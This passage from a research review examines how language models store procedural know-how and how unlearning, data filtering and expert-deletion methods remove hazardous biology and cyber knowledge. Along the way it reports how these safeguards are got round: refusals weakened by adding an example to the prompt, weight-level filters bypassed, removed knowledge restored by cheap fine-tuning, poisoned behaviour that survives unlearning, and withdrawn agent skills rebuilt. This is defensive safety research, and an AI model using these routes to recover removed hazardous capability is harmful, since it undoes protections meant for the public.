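Comparisons between layers also need care because the grids have different shapes. In the travel model, the MLP updates used the most directions in absolute terms, partly because their grids are larger. As a share of the directions available, they used about 65%, compared with 46% for the query updates and 75% for the key and value updates. Shape affects Altaf's concentration measure even for random grids. A random grid shaped like an MLP layer in Qwen2.5-0.5B scores about 49% of the maximum, and a square one 25%.

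Dennis and colleagues also argue that no rank-128 method could succeed, because none could reproduce more than about half of the full fine-tuning update. This shows that LoRA can't copy that update, but a different one might still work. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that the two methods change the weights in different ways even when they perform equally well, and *Behemoth* reports that different updates can produce the same edit. The behavioural results are still evidence that LoRA struggled with these procedures, but the rank of an update does not show where a model stores what it has learned.

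### Arithmetic

Arithmetic is a harder case for all three views. Models can add numbers they have never seen together, which counts against a pure storage view, but they do so using narrow rules rather than one general mechanism.

Some of these rules closely resemble stored facts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers broke the model's activations into features, which are patterns that each stand for something recognisable, and traced which features affected which. On the pathway for the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 indicated that the answer ends in 5.

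That feature could be written as a triple, (6 + 9, last digit, 5), but the model applies it in different calculations. It was active when the model predicted the end time of an astronomical measurement and the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was founded in 1960. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, matching the last digit of the new sum.

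The same item can have the form of stored content but be used as machinery. Deleting it would remove one small fact about addition and also damage work on astronomy tables and citations. The mixed view can accommodate this only if we drop the assumption that facts and procedures are always separate.

The researchers also asked the model how it had found the answer. Its reply described the carry-the-one method taught in school, which was not the method they had observed. A model's own account is therefore a poor guide to what a skill consists of.

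### Diagnosing a runny batch

Suppose a cook asks a model why their yoghurt is still runny after twelve hours, when the same starter worked last week. On the storage view, the model retrieves a list of causes and perhaps a similar case from a forum. On the machinery view, it uses a general ability to rule out causes. On the mixed view, it needs that ability, some facts about starters and temperature, and enough access to those facts to raise temperature as a possible cause without the cook mentioning it.

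The closest evidence comes from a medical case that Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku. A woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, a headache, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests. The model was asked to name one more symptom to ask about, and it answered disturbed vision. Features for her symptoms had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. The pre-eclampsia features had then activated features for other symptoms of the disorder. Features for a rival diagnosis, a gallbladder or bile duct problem, were also active.

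When the researchers suppressed the features for pre-eclampsia, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis. The model had lost one item of medical content but still chose a question using what remained, as the mixed view would predict. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) adds that if the model had relied on superficial associations, the connections should have run straight from the words of the prompt to the answer.

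However, this was a single textbook case. In another, about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the researchers could not tell whether the model was weighing two diagnoses. Their tracing method also shows only part of what happens inside the model.

Tan, Xue and colleagues, in *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, found both direct associations and longer chains in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In one case, the model linked symptoms such as thrush directly to HIV, but gave more weight to a chain from fever through flu and pneumococcal infection to tuberculosis, the wrong diagnosis. After they fine-tuned the MLP layers on medical questions and left attention unchanged, the model followed a sounder chain, through infections that occur when immunity is weak, and correctly diagnosed HIV.

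If changing only the MLP layers can correct a model's diagnosis, the error may have come more from faulty medical content than from a faulty procedure. The evidence is thin, since accuracy on a wider test rose only from 50.8% to 52.3%, and the researchers chose the cases they traced. Peng and colleagues showed that MLP layers can learn procedures too.

Other medical work suggests that models use some of the same components for diagnosis and other tasks. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study of a medical model in which certain circuits detected symptoms whether the model was diagnosing, recommending treatment or summarising. A model can also fail to use information it holds. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested two models on recognising patients who needed urgent care, using 400 cases. The models' activations represented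 the necessary information almost perfectly, but the models still made mistakes, and four methods of intervening on their activations could not reliably correct them.

The mixed view therefore fits diagnosis best so far. It predicts that a model without facts about yoghurt starters would still rule out causes of a failed batch sensibly but might never suspect the starter. A model that had lost the ability to rule out causes would also do badly at diagnosing faulty software or bread that hasn't risen.

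### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a study of what happens inside a model while it follows or troubleshoots a real laboratory protocol. *K-Bench* (2026) lists several tests of how well models handle protocols, including one where they must find planted errors, but these tests measure the quality of a model's answers and not how it produces them. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to scientific protocols.

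A harmless experiment could go a long way towards deciding between the three views. Researchers could invent a relative of yoghurt, with its own cultures, temperatures and ways of failing, so that no model could have read about it. They would then proceed as follows:

1. Train copies of one model on equal amounts of different material: facts about the food, its protocol, or worked diagnoses of failed batches. Train another copy on all three. The copy that learns only facts provides the control that Dennis and colleagues lacked.
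2. In the copy trained on everything, find the smallest set of parts that it needs to diagnose failed batches.
3. Switch those parts off, and test the model on new failures of the invented food, first without help and then with all the relevant facts in the prompt.
4. Test the same damaged model on failed bread, faulty software and unrelated facts.

Supplying the facts in the prompt makes diagnosis more like graph search, because the model no longer has to remember anything about the food. The results would then point to different views:

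| Diagnosis with the facts supplied | Diagnosis of bread and software | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers | Unharmed | The model had lost stored content |
| Still fails | Also fails | The model had lost general machinery |
| Still fails | Unharmed | The skill has parts of its own |

The mixed view predicts that researchers could produce either of the first two results, depending on which parts they switched off. None of the three views predicts the last result. It would be the most useful one for a developer, who could then remove one kind of troubleshooting and leave the rest. It could happen if training had compiled facts and general procedures into something specific to the food, as Anderson believed practice does in people.

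Step 2 is the hardest. *A Highly Clean Recipe Dataset with Ingredient States Annotation* (2025) records the condition of the ingredients after each step of a recipe. With similar labels, researchers could train probes to read from the model's activations whether the milk was still hot when the starter went in. To check that the model uses this information, they could copy activations from one run into another, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) does. Here they would copy activations from a run about a batch with cool milk into a run about one with hot milk and see whether the diagnosis changes.

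The researchers would also need to guard against a search that finds separate parts because it rewards separateness, as the search for format-specific parts in factual recall did. They should choose the parts using some failures, test them on others, and compare the damage with that from switching off the same number of random parts. They should test the model both with and without reasoning before it answers. They should then retrain the damaged model on 1% of the original material. If it could again diagnose failures outside that sample, the parts they had switched off probably provided access to know-how stored elsewhere in the weights.

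## Removing know-how from a trained model

Removal methods mainly target single facts, everything a model knows about a topic, or whole skills such as writing code. Protocols and troubleshooting fall between these targets, so a method's effect on them mostly has to be inferred from how the method works.

### Removing one fact at a time

Making a model forget one fact and nothing else is surprisingly hard. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, calculated that when an ordinary update weakens a small Llama model's recall that Paris is the capital of France, it weakens the model's recall that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as much. The update can make "Paris" a less likely answer in many ways, such as by making the model forget what "capital" means. Similarly, a model trained not to give 110°F as the temperature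 for incubating yoghurt might forget what incubation is.

Their method, CIR, removes the general part of each update before applying it. At each token, the change to an MLP layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the activation *a* that enters the weights and the gradient at their output. CIR strips from each vector whatever the forget texts have in common. For the activation:

*a*′ = *a* − (*a*·*m*)*m*

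*a*_pure = *a*′ − Σ (*a*′·*p*ᵢ)*p*ᵢ

Here *m* is the direction of the average activation, and the *p*ᵢ are the directions in which activations vary most. Sondej and Yang removed 24 of these directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients, which should leave only what is specific to the fact.

They also had to choose what to train against. Lowering the score of the correct answer stopped the model from producing it but not from picking it out of a list. Penalising MLP outputs that still resembled the original ones worked better.

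They tested CIR on Llama 3.1 8B with hazardous biology and cyber facts from WMDP, stopping when the model's error on ordinary text rose by 0.1%. Then they trained the model on other facts from the same field to see whether the removed ones came back. After this retraining, CIR's reduction in accuracy was 80 times as large as the best rival method's in biology and 30 times as large in cyber, even though the rivals were allowed to do 30 times as much general damage. These ratios are less impressive than they sound, because they compare CIR with very small reductions. The best rival's lasting reduction in biology was at most 1.25 percentage points, since accuracy cannot fall by more than 100. A simpler version of CIR, with no training on a retain set, left accuracy at 51% in biology and 41% in cyber, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

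CIR takes one to three seconds of computing per fact on a single GPU. A developer could use it to remove a yoghurt recipe's temperatures from a model, but the model would probably still know the order of the steps and how to diagnose a failed batch. Sondej and Yang warn that the method assumes common representations are irrelevant, which suits facts but not tendencies such as deceptiveness. It doesn't suit troubleshooting either, because a model uses that skill on yoghurt, bread and software, so CIR would tend to leave it intact.

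A fact removed in one language may also survive in others. The ordinary update against "Paris" had 54% as much effect on the same sentence in German, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese. A developer may therefore have to remove a fact separately in several languages. The same may be true of question formats, because a model may use different parts to recall the fact in each format.

*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) takes whole passages and finds the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability, which tend to be names, dates and technical terms. It then trains the model to stop predicting those tokens and to keep its predictions for the rest of the passage unchanged. In one test on facts about people and other entities, the overlap between the model's continuations and the original text fell from 100% to 11.3%, close to the 11.9% for a model never trained on the text.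 The model's general knowledge did not decline. On news articles, the model forgot roughly as much as retraining would have made it forget, but its score for knowledge it should have kept fell from 0.55 to 0.39.

After SHRED, a model might give the right steps of a protocol in the right order but with the wrong numbers. In a yoghurt recipe, for example, the unlikely tokens include the quantities and temperatures, while "cool the milk" is fairly predictable once the milk is hot. The wrong numbers would spoil a batch, but anyone with a recipe book could correct them.

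### Disrupting a whole topic

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which researchers introduced together with WMDP in 2024, targets a topic instead of a list of facts. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, give its loss function as:

*L* = *L*_forget + α *L*_retain

*L*_forget = average over forget texts of Σ ‖*M*(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖²

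*L*_retain = average over retain texts of Σ ‖*M*(*t*) − *M*₀(*t*)‖²

*M*(*t*) is the activation at token *t* in the model during training, and *M*₀(*t*) is the activation in the original model. The direction *u* is random and fixed in advance, and *c* sets how far to push activations in that direction. The first term moves the activations for every hazardous text towards the same meaningless point, which leaves later layers with little usable information. The second term keeps activations for other texts close to their original values.

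RMU should therefore affect facts, protocols and troubleshooting together, provided that the question resembles the forget texts. If those texts were about yoghurt, the model might talk nonsense about starters, and perhaps about kefir too. It might still give sensible advice about "a warm liquid that should have thickened overnight", because those words might not trigger the disruption. Easley and Farquhar (2025) found in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* that models treated with RMU sometimes produced text that was mostly the word "of", so a user can often tell that something is wrong.

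RMU's effect varies a lot between models. Atil and colleagues multiplied a score for forgetting by a score for retained general knowledge, after correcting both for guessing. RMU raised the result from 0.28 to 0.40 for Mistral 7B, but by no more than 0.01 for three other models of similar size. The researchers also developed a variant that compares only the directions of activations and adjusts α during training. It beat RMU on three of the models but scored zero on Llama 3.1 8B. A model scores zero if its general knowledge falls to the level of guessing.

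Atil and colleagues argue that different kinds of unwanted behaviour need different training objectives. A loss like RMU's reduced toxic language by only 2% to 3%, while a loss they designed for toxicity reduced it by 6% to 24%. But they group factual and procedural information together as "dangerous knowledge". If skills and facts work differently inside a model, their argument is also a reason to design a separate objective for each.

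### Protecting nearby science

The retain set in RMU is usually general text, which does little to protect harmless work close to the dangerous topic. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to protect that work directly. The method starts from pairs of questions, one hazardous and one harmless, in the same field. It records the activations for the harmless questions and finds the few directions *V* that account for 95% of their energy. It then restricts the change Δ*W* to a grid of weights:

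*W*_new = *W* + Δ*W*(*I* − *VV*ᵀ)

The bracket deletes any part of an activation that lies along *V*, so the change cannot affect that part. In the layers Ronchetti edited, these directions took up only about 8% of the space, leaving most of it available for unlearning.

Ronchetti trained four small models to get worse at predicting hazardous cyber text, changing only the output weights of attention in the last quarter of the layers:

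| Model | Hazardous requests answered | WMDP cyber accuracy | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Qwen answered far fewer hazardous requests but knew almost as much as before. SmolLM had hardly ever refused before, and it did not start refusing. Granite lost hazardous knowledge, but also a great deal of general knowledge. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusing and does not erase the facts. This fits the choice of late attention layers, which in the standard account of recall deliver facts rather than store them.

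All four models still answered at least 99.6% of the harmless questions, but Ronchetti counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if it was wrong. The refusals were also fragile. In a separate test after unlearning, Qwen answered 1.5% of hazardous requests, but 15.8% when the prompt also contained one harmless question with its answer. Ronchetti did not compare the method with RMU.

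A method like this would probably preserve troubleshooting ability by design. If the harmless questions include some about failed experiments, the ability to diagnose those failures lies among the protected directions, and a malicious user can use it too.

### Removing a skill

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, made an early attempt to remove a skill, which in their case was coding. They scored each neuron by how active it was on code compared with other text:

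score = average |activation| on the forget set ÷ (average |activation| on the retain set + ε)

The researchers deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, measured again, and repeated the process. In Meta's OPT-6.7B, when accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%, accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%. When accuracy on code had fallen by about 80%, accuracy on general text had fallen by 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text. A dangerous branch of biology would probably be similarly hard to separate from the rest of biology.

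Accuracy here means predicting the next token of existing code, much of which is brackets and indentation. The results don't show how well the models could write or repair a program before or after the removal.

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, found that this kind of pruning could fail badly. When they used it to remove coding and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense after losing just 0.01% of their neurons, probably because the two skills share neurons. Their first alternative, Neuron Adjust, leaves every neuron in place and changes its value while the model runs. They measured each neuron's typical input on the skill to forget (mean μ_f, spread σ_f) and on the skill to keep (μ_r, σ_r). If an input *v* looks more typical of the forgotten skill, the method usually replaces it with:

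*v*_new = μ_r − σ_r(*v* − μ_f)/σ_f

This moves the value into the range for the retained skill and flips it to the other side of the average, as a penalty.

Their second method, Key Space Detection, looks at all the neurons in an MLP layer together. Questions that call on the same skill produce similar patterns of activity, so the researchers drew a box around the patterns for the skill they wanted to remove:

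μᵢ − ασᵢ < *k*ᵢ < μᵢ + ασᵢ for every neuron *i*

Here *k*ᵢ is the activity of neuron *i*, μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and spread of that activity on the forget set, and α sets the size of the box. When a question produces activity inside the box, the system stops and prints "Your query is not valid."

They tested both methods on school mathematics, short Python problems and reading comprehension in seven languages. With Key Space Detection, performance on the target skill fell by more than 80% in most cases, while other skills and general knowledge fell by less than 10%. Neuron Adjust worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi, but using it to remove German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also significantly reduced performance in at least one other language.

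Key Space Detection does better because it leaves the weights unchanged. The model can still do mathematics whenever a question falls outside the box, but anyone who has the weights can also run the model without the check. Under the classification proposed by Yoon and colleagues, it is a filter on the deployed system. That may be enough for a company that runs the model on its own servers. For troubleshooting, though, the box would have to cover every way of describing a failed experiment, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can target only abilities that a dataset captures.

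### The case for deleting a few essential facts

A developer might be able to disable a procedure by deleting the facts it requires, without changing the skill itself, because a procedure can fail if a single fact is missing. If a procedure needs *n* facts and the model keeps each with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that it keeps all of them is *q*ⁿ. With ten facts and an 80% chance of keeping each one, this is about 11%.

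A fact missing from a model can also hinder a user more than a gap in a recipe, because models often fill gaps with plausible errors. In the Active Site trial, bad advice about which pieces of DNA to use held back novices who could not easily notice the mistake. Deleting facts takes few resources and spares the abilities that legitimate users need. A developer can check each deletion separately.

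The calculation assumes that the facts are independent and that none can be replaced. But a model can often work out a missing fact, such as the incubation temperature, from others it has kept, and a cook without a starter can use a spoonful of shop yoghurt. If a procedure has several workable routes, even fewer facts are essential.

The user can also supply a missing fact in the prompt, or the model can look it up if it has a search tool. Deleting a fact that appears on the first page of search results may therefore lower a test score without reducing uplift much. The best facts to delete are hard to find elsewhere, such as details the model learned from scattered sources, but these are also the facts a model is least likely to have learned reliably.

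Someone also has to list the facts to remove. Sondej and Yang worked with 347 WMDP questions and expect that real safety would require removing orders of magnitude more facts. Experts would have to do a lot of work to write good forget texts, and publishing those texts would be a security risk.

A developer could instead try to damage the general ability to follow and repair procedures, but Sondej and Yang's results suggest that the damage might not last. They compared 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same further training. Anything a model forgot before its error on retained text had risen by 0.1% stayed forgotten, but what it forgot later usually came back. They think the later forgetting broke representations that harmless and hazardous knowledge share, and that training on other text can repair those representations.

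This evidence concerns facts, so applying it to skills is a guess. But troubleshooting depends more than most facts do on parts of the model that other abilities also use, and further training on harmless biology might restore it. Facts may therefore be the only part of a procedure that a developer can remove selectively and permanently, which is the practical reason to delete them. Deletion is a weak defence against a user who knows which facts are missing, though it works better against a novice.

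### What a WMDP score measures

WMDP, the usual benchmark for these methods, has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions. Researchers rate an unlearning method higher the closer it brings a model's score to 25%, the score expected from random guessing, as long as the model keeps its general knowledge.

Some of the questions are harmless. Easley and Farquhar read a sample of 128 of the 1,987 cyber questions and judged that 20 did not test dangerous knowledge. One of these asks which command changes a file's permissions. A model that has lost only the dangerous knowledge should still answer such questions. Their model, Gemma 2 9B, originally scored 58%. If it kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed the rest, its new score would be:

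(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) ÷ 128 ≈ 0.30

Ideally, the model would still answer all the harmless questions in this part of WMDP correctly and guess on the rest, scoring about 37%. A score of 25% is therefore a sign that the method removed too much.

Other questions are easy to guess. Sondej and Yang looked at 28 cyber questions after unlearning and retraining. Accuracy had gone up again on 21 of them, and the correct answer was the longest option for 11 of those, compared with one of the other seven. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some of the apparent recovery was good guessing.

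The texts that researchers use to make models forget are another weakness. Sondej and Yang write that the existing biology and cyber collections consist mostly of harmless text, so a method trained on them may often target the wrong material. They avoided this by writing three sentences for each test question and using those as the forget set. This cleanly tests whether a model can forget particular facts, but it provides little evidence about dangerous facts that the test doesn't cover, which CIR would presumably leave intact.

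A model's test score can also be a poor guide to what it writes. Easley and Farquhar compared RMU with their own method, which trains a model to represent a harmful request as it would a harmless one. RMU lowered Gemma's accuracy on the cyber questions slightly more, by 24.0 percentage points against 21.2. But their method raised the model's error in predicting written answers to hazardous questions by 5.4, compared with 1.7 for RMU. Ronchetti's Qwen model refused most hazardous requests but kept its score on WMDP, where a successful result is a lower score.

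A drop in WMDP accuracy is even weaker evidence about protocols and troubleshooting. Some of the benchmark's biology questions involve troubleshooting, but Sondej and Yang started from a version that leaves out the skill-based questions, then kept only questions with short answers, so their results exclude the part of WMDP closest to know-how. Even with the skill-based questions included, picking one of four answers is very different from finding out why something failed. A model could also lose the ability to answer the questions and still follow a protocol that someone pastes into the prompt.

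### A test with harmless know-how

Researchers could measure the loss of know-how directly by making a model unlearn something harmless. Yoghurt would do, because the test needs a topic that the model already knows well. They would use pages about yoghurt as the forget set and pages about cheese, bread and other subjects as the retain set. Whoever applies the unlearning method should not see the test, which would have four parts:

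1. **Facts.** The model answers short questions without a list of options, in several wordings and languages.
2. **Following a protocol.** The model reads a recipe and a description of what the cook has done so far, including one departure from the recipe, and says what to do next.
3. **Repair.** The researchers simulate failed batches, each with one hidden cause. The model can ask for a few checks, such as a thermometer reading, before it names the cause and a remedy.
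4. **Adaptation.** The model plans a batch with an unfamiliar milk.

The model would take each part with no help, with the relevant facts in the prompt, and with a search tool. The most informative result would be how much know-how remains once the facts are back:

know-how kept = (*s* − *g*) ÷ (*s*₀ − *g*)

Here *s* is the unlearned model's score on repair with the facts supplied, *s*₀ is the original model's score with the same facts, and *g* is the score from guessing. A value near 1 would mean that the method had removed only facts. If the value were near 0, testing the model on failed bread and faulty software would show whether the loss was specific to yoghurt. Ronchetti's prompt test does not show whether the method removed only facts, because it added harmless examples rather than the missing facts.

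The same design would work for computer security with a broken but harmless program, which the model could run and try to fix.

A trial with people would come closer to measuring uplift. Beginners would try to make a difficult yoghurt, perhaps from oat milk, using the internet alone, the internet plus the original model, or the internet plus the unlearned model. Staff could judge success by whether the yoghurt sets and reaches a chosen acidity. If the true success rates with the two models were 80% and 60%, about 80 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the two AI groups did equally well in a trial of that size, unlearning would have added little safety, even if it had greatly reduced the model's test score.

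### Abilities that outlive their data

Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for an ability that a model gained at least partly from the forget set and can apply to cases outside it. Their main example is a company that trains a model on another company's worked mathematics without permission and later has to undo that training. The model might refuse every problem in the disputed data and still be better at mathematics from having trained on them. A test made up of those problems would not detect that improvement.

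Troubleshooting would be a derived capability if a model had learned it from thousands of accounts of failed experiments. Yoon and colleagues recommend testing for such abilities with new tasks that share no questions with the forget set, and comparing the results with those of a model that never saw the data. Since retraining a large model without the data is too expensive, they suggest substitutes, such as smaller models trained with and without the data, or a copy of the large model saved before it was trained on the data.

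The best evidence that abilities survive attempts to remove the data behind them comes from poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples that cause bad behaviour later. Yoon and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which unlearning methods often failed to remove the behaviour even when researchers supplied the exact poisoned examples. Poisoning resembles a skill in that its effect appears on inputs that were never in the training data, though it is not itself a skill.

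A model retrained without the hazardous material might still have learned to troubleshoot from other material, so a developer worried about misuse needs a different standard, such as how much the model helps a novice. Filtering material out before training has the same problem, because a model can build one ability from many sources.

### Know-how outside the weights

Removing know-how from the weights is also not enough if the model can read it elsewhere. Many AI agents now use skill files, which are written procedures, often with scripts, that the agent opens when a task requires them. An agent with such a file needs only the general ability to follow it.

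Deleting the file may not be enough either. In *OBLIVION*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after an owner withdraws one of an agent's skills. Traces of the skill can survive in old transcripts, archives, saved memories and tool descriptions, and the agent may be able to rebuild the skill from them. The researchers built 88 test cases in which a withdrawn skill could return, for instance as a new script or a new entry in the agent's list of tools, and without a defence it returned in all of them.

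The defence first deletes traces of the skill from every known location. It then tracks leftover material while the agent works, and intervenes if the agent is about to save it in a form that would make the skill usable again. The agent may still read or summarise old files, since ordinary work often requires it. With the defence on, the skill returned in 10 of the 88 cases, and the agent still completed all the harmless tasks. In a second set of 30 cases based on known attacks, the skill returned in 6.

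These figures probably reflect the design of the test cases more than the behaviour of agents in use. The files were dummies, the dangerous actions were simulated, and a success rate of 100% without a defence suggests that the researchers wrote the cases so that the skill could always come back. The defence often logged a suspicious step without blocking it, and Shan and colleagues caution that logging is not evidence of what a live system would prevent.

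Searching an agent's files for traces of a withdrawn skill is much easier than searching a model's weights. But the owner can only search systems it controls, and the search does nothing about copies of the procedure that users have kept.

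## Keeping know-how out, or in a removable part, during training

A method for removing knowledge from a trained model has to find that knowledge among billions of weights that also serve other purposes. A developer who controls training can try to avoid this problem by keeping hazardous text out of the training data, or by confining what the model learns from it to a part the developer can later delete. Some newer methods apply similar ideas to models that are already trained. Almost all tests so far have measured knowledge of facts.

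### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The models differed in how strictly the researchers had removed text related to biological weapons. The full filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for words on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. About nine in ten documents contain too few of these words to need further checks, and they stay in.
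2. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those it scores as hazardous.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. Even the two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training needed.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On WMDP's biology questions, they scored no better than guessing when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. They also did worse than the unfiltered model when the questions were multiple-choice, although circuit-breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text, lowered those scores slightly more.

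Filtering was much harder to reverse than protections added after training. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, over ten times as much as the other models. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit-breaking, one of the protections added after training, but had no effect on the filtered models, as expected if they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

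Training for ten thousand steps is still cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the bigger obstacle, since WMDP's texts and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also failed to stop models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. Circuit-breaking prevented this, but no defence worked when fine-tuning was combined with supplied abstracts. Filtering had apparently removed stored knowledge but left the ability to use information in a text. However, finding an answer in an abstract is mostly reading, so this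 doesn't show that a filtered model could troubleshoot an experiment if given the facts.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only knowledge, using multiple-choice questions. They suspect that filtering works for scientific facts because these are precise and appear in few documents. Filtering has worked less well against toxic language, which needs no precise knowledge. Troubleshooting falls between the two, since it needs some precise facts but people also demonstrate it in documents on almost every practical subject.

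A document filter can also miss a hazardous passage in a harmless document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore labelled individual tokens. During training, the model either processed the unwanted tokens without learning to predict them or received a placeholder instead. They tested this on a harmless subject, trying to keep out medicine while preserving biology. Their best model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

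Models trained this way scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One set describes clinical cases and tests something closer to know-how, because diagnosing a patient is a kind of troubleshooting. But a model that has never read about a disease will fail to diagnose it however well it reasons, so we can't tell from the scores whether the filter removed any diagnostic skill.

### Steering knowledge into weights that the developer can delete

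Filters make mistakes in both directions. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, point out that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Their alternative, Selective Gradient Masking, keeps every document but controls which weights learn from it. They reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer for the target topic, then apply these rules:

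| Document's label | Reserved weights during reading | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Target topic | On | Reserved weights only |
| Uncertain | On | All weights |
| Harmless | Set to zero | All except the reserved weights |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The rest of the model can function without them because it was trained to do so under the rule for harmless documents.

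Mislabelled documents matter less than with a filter. Suppose yoghurt is the target and the classifier is unsure about one yoghurt page. By the time the model trains on that page, the reserved weights already help it predict text about yoghurt, so it uses them there too, and training mostly adjusts those weights. Shilov and colleagues confirmed that, in a trained model, the reserved weights received much stronger updates from unlabelled target text than from other text.

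They measured the effect by training a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. In one run, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, without a label. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens:

leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 1, since the model would learn from all of it. Leakage in this model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Larger models had lower leakage, though the largest model was still tiny.

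In a more realistic test, the researchers removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Compared with filtering, their method made the model worse at predicting biology articles for any given level of general knowledge, but it used about 5% more computing. Restoring the lost biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 50 after RMU. But it also took 350 steps after strict filtering and 325 after weaker filtering, so the method's advantage over filtering is more precise removal, not longer-lasting removal.

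Spanish is a skill in the sense that a model can write sentences it has never seen, but it is unusually easy to separate because its vocabulary marks nearly every sentence. Shilov and colleagues also measured only how well the model predicted text. A way of diagnosing failures that applies to both yoghurt and cheese would probably be harder to separate. When a harmless page explains how a fault in a batch of cheese was traced, the rule switches off the reserved weights and trains the others to follow the reasoning without them. The method would therefore train the shared skill into the weights that the developer keeps.

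### Moving knowledge within a finished model

Selective Gradient Masking requires training from scratch. REX, a method that Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, starts from a finished model of a type called a mixture of experts. Such a model has many small MLP networks, or experts, in each layer, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. REX has four steps:

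1. Add eight new experts to each layer, by copying the experts that hazardous text uses most compared with ordinary text. Weaken the originals.
2. Continue training on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts. Ordinary text changes only the old ones, with the new ones switched off. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts.
3. Delete the new experts.
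4. Use RMU to clean up what remains.

The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. The last two rows give the results after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, from which the researchers had removed the life-science material:

| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
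| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Cleanup alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Deletion and cleanup, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Cleanup alone, then fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Deleting the new experts left most of the knowledge in place. Before cleanup, the three models kept 65% to 84% of their original advantage over guessing. Jin and colleagues explain that some knowledge remains in the old experts and some in attention and other parts that step 2 leaves unchanged. The new experts did hold some specific knowledge, though, since deleting the same number of old experts at random from Intern-S2 hardly changed its score.

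Fine-tuning on harmless text returned Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 almost exactly to their scores before cleanup, so in those two models only the effect of the deletion seems to have lasted. Jin and colleagues emphasise lower scores after fine-tuning (42.8%, 55.0% and 41.3%), which they obtained by putting the new experts back, fine-tuning the whole model and then deleting the experts again. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the model does not have the deleted experts. The higher scores in the table are therefore probably a better guide to what that person could recover.

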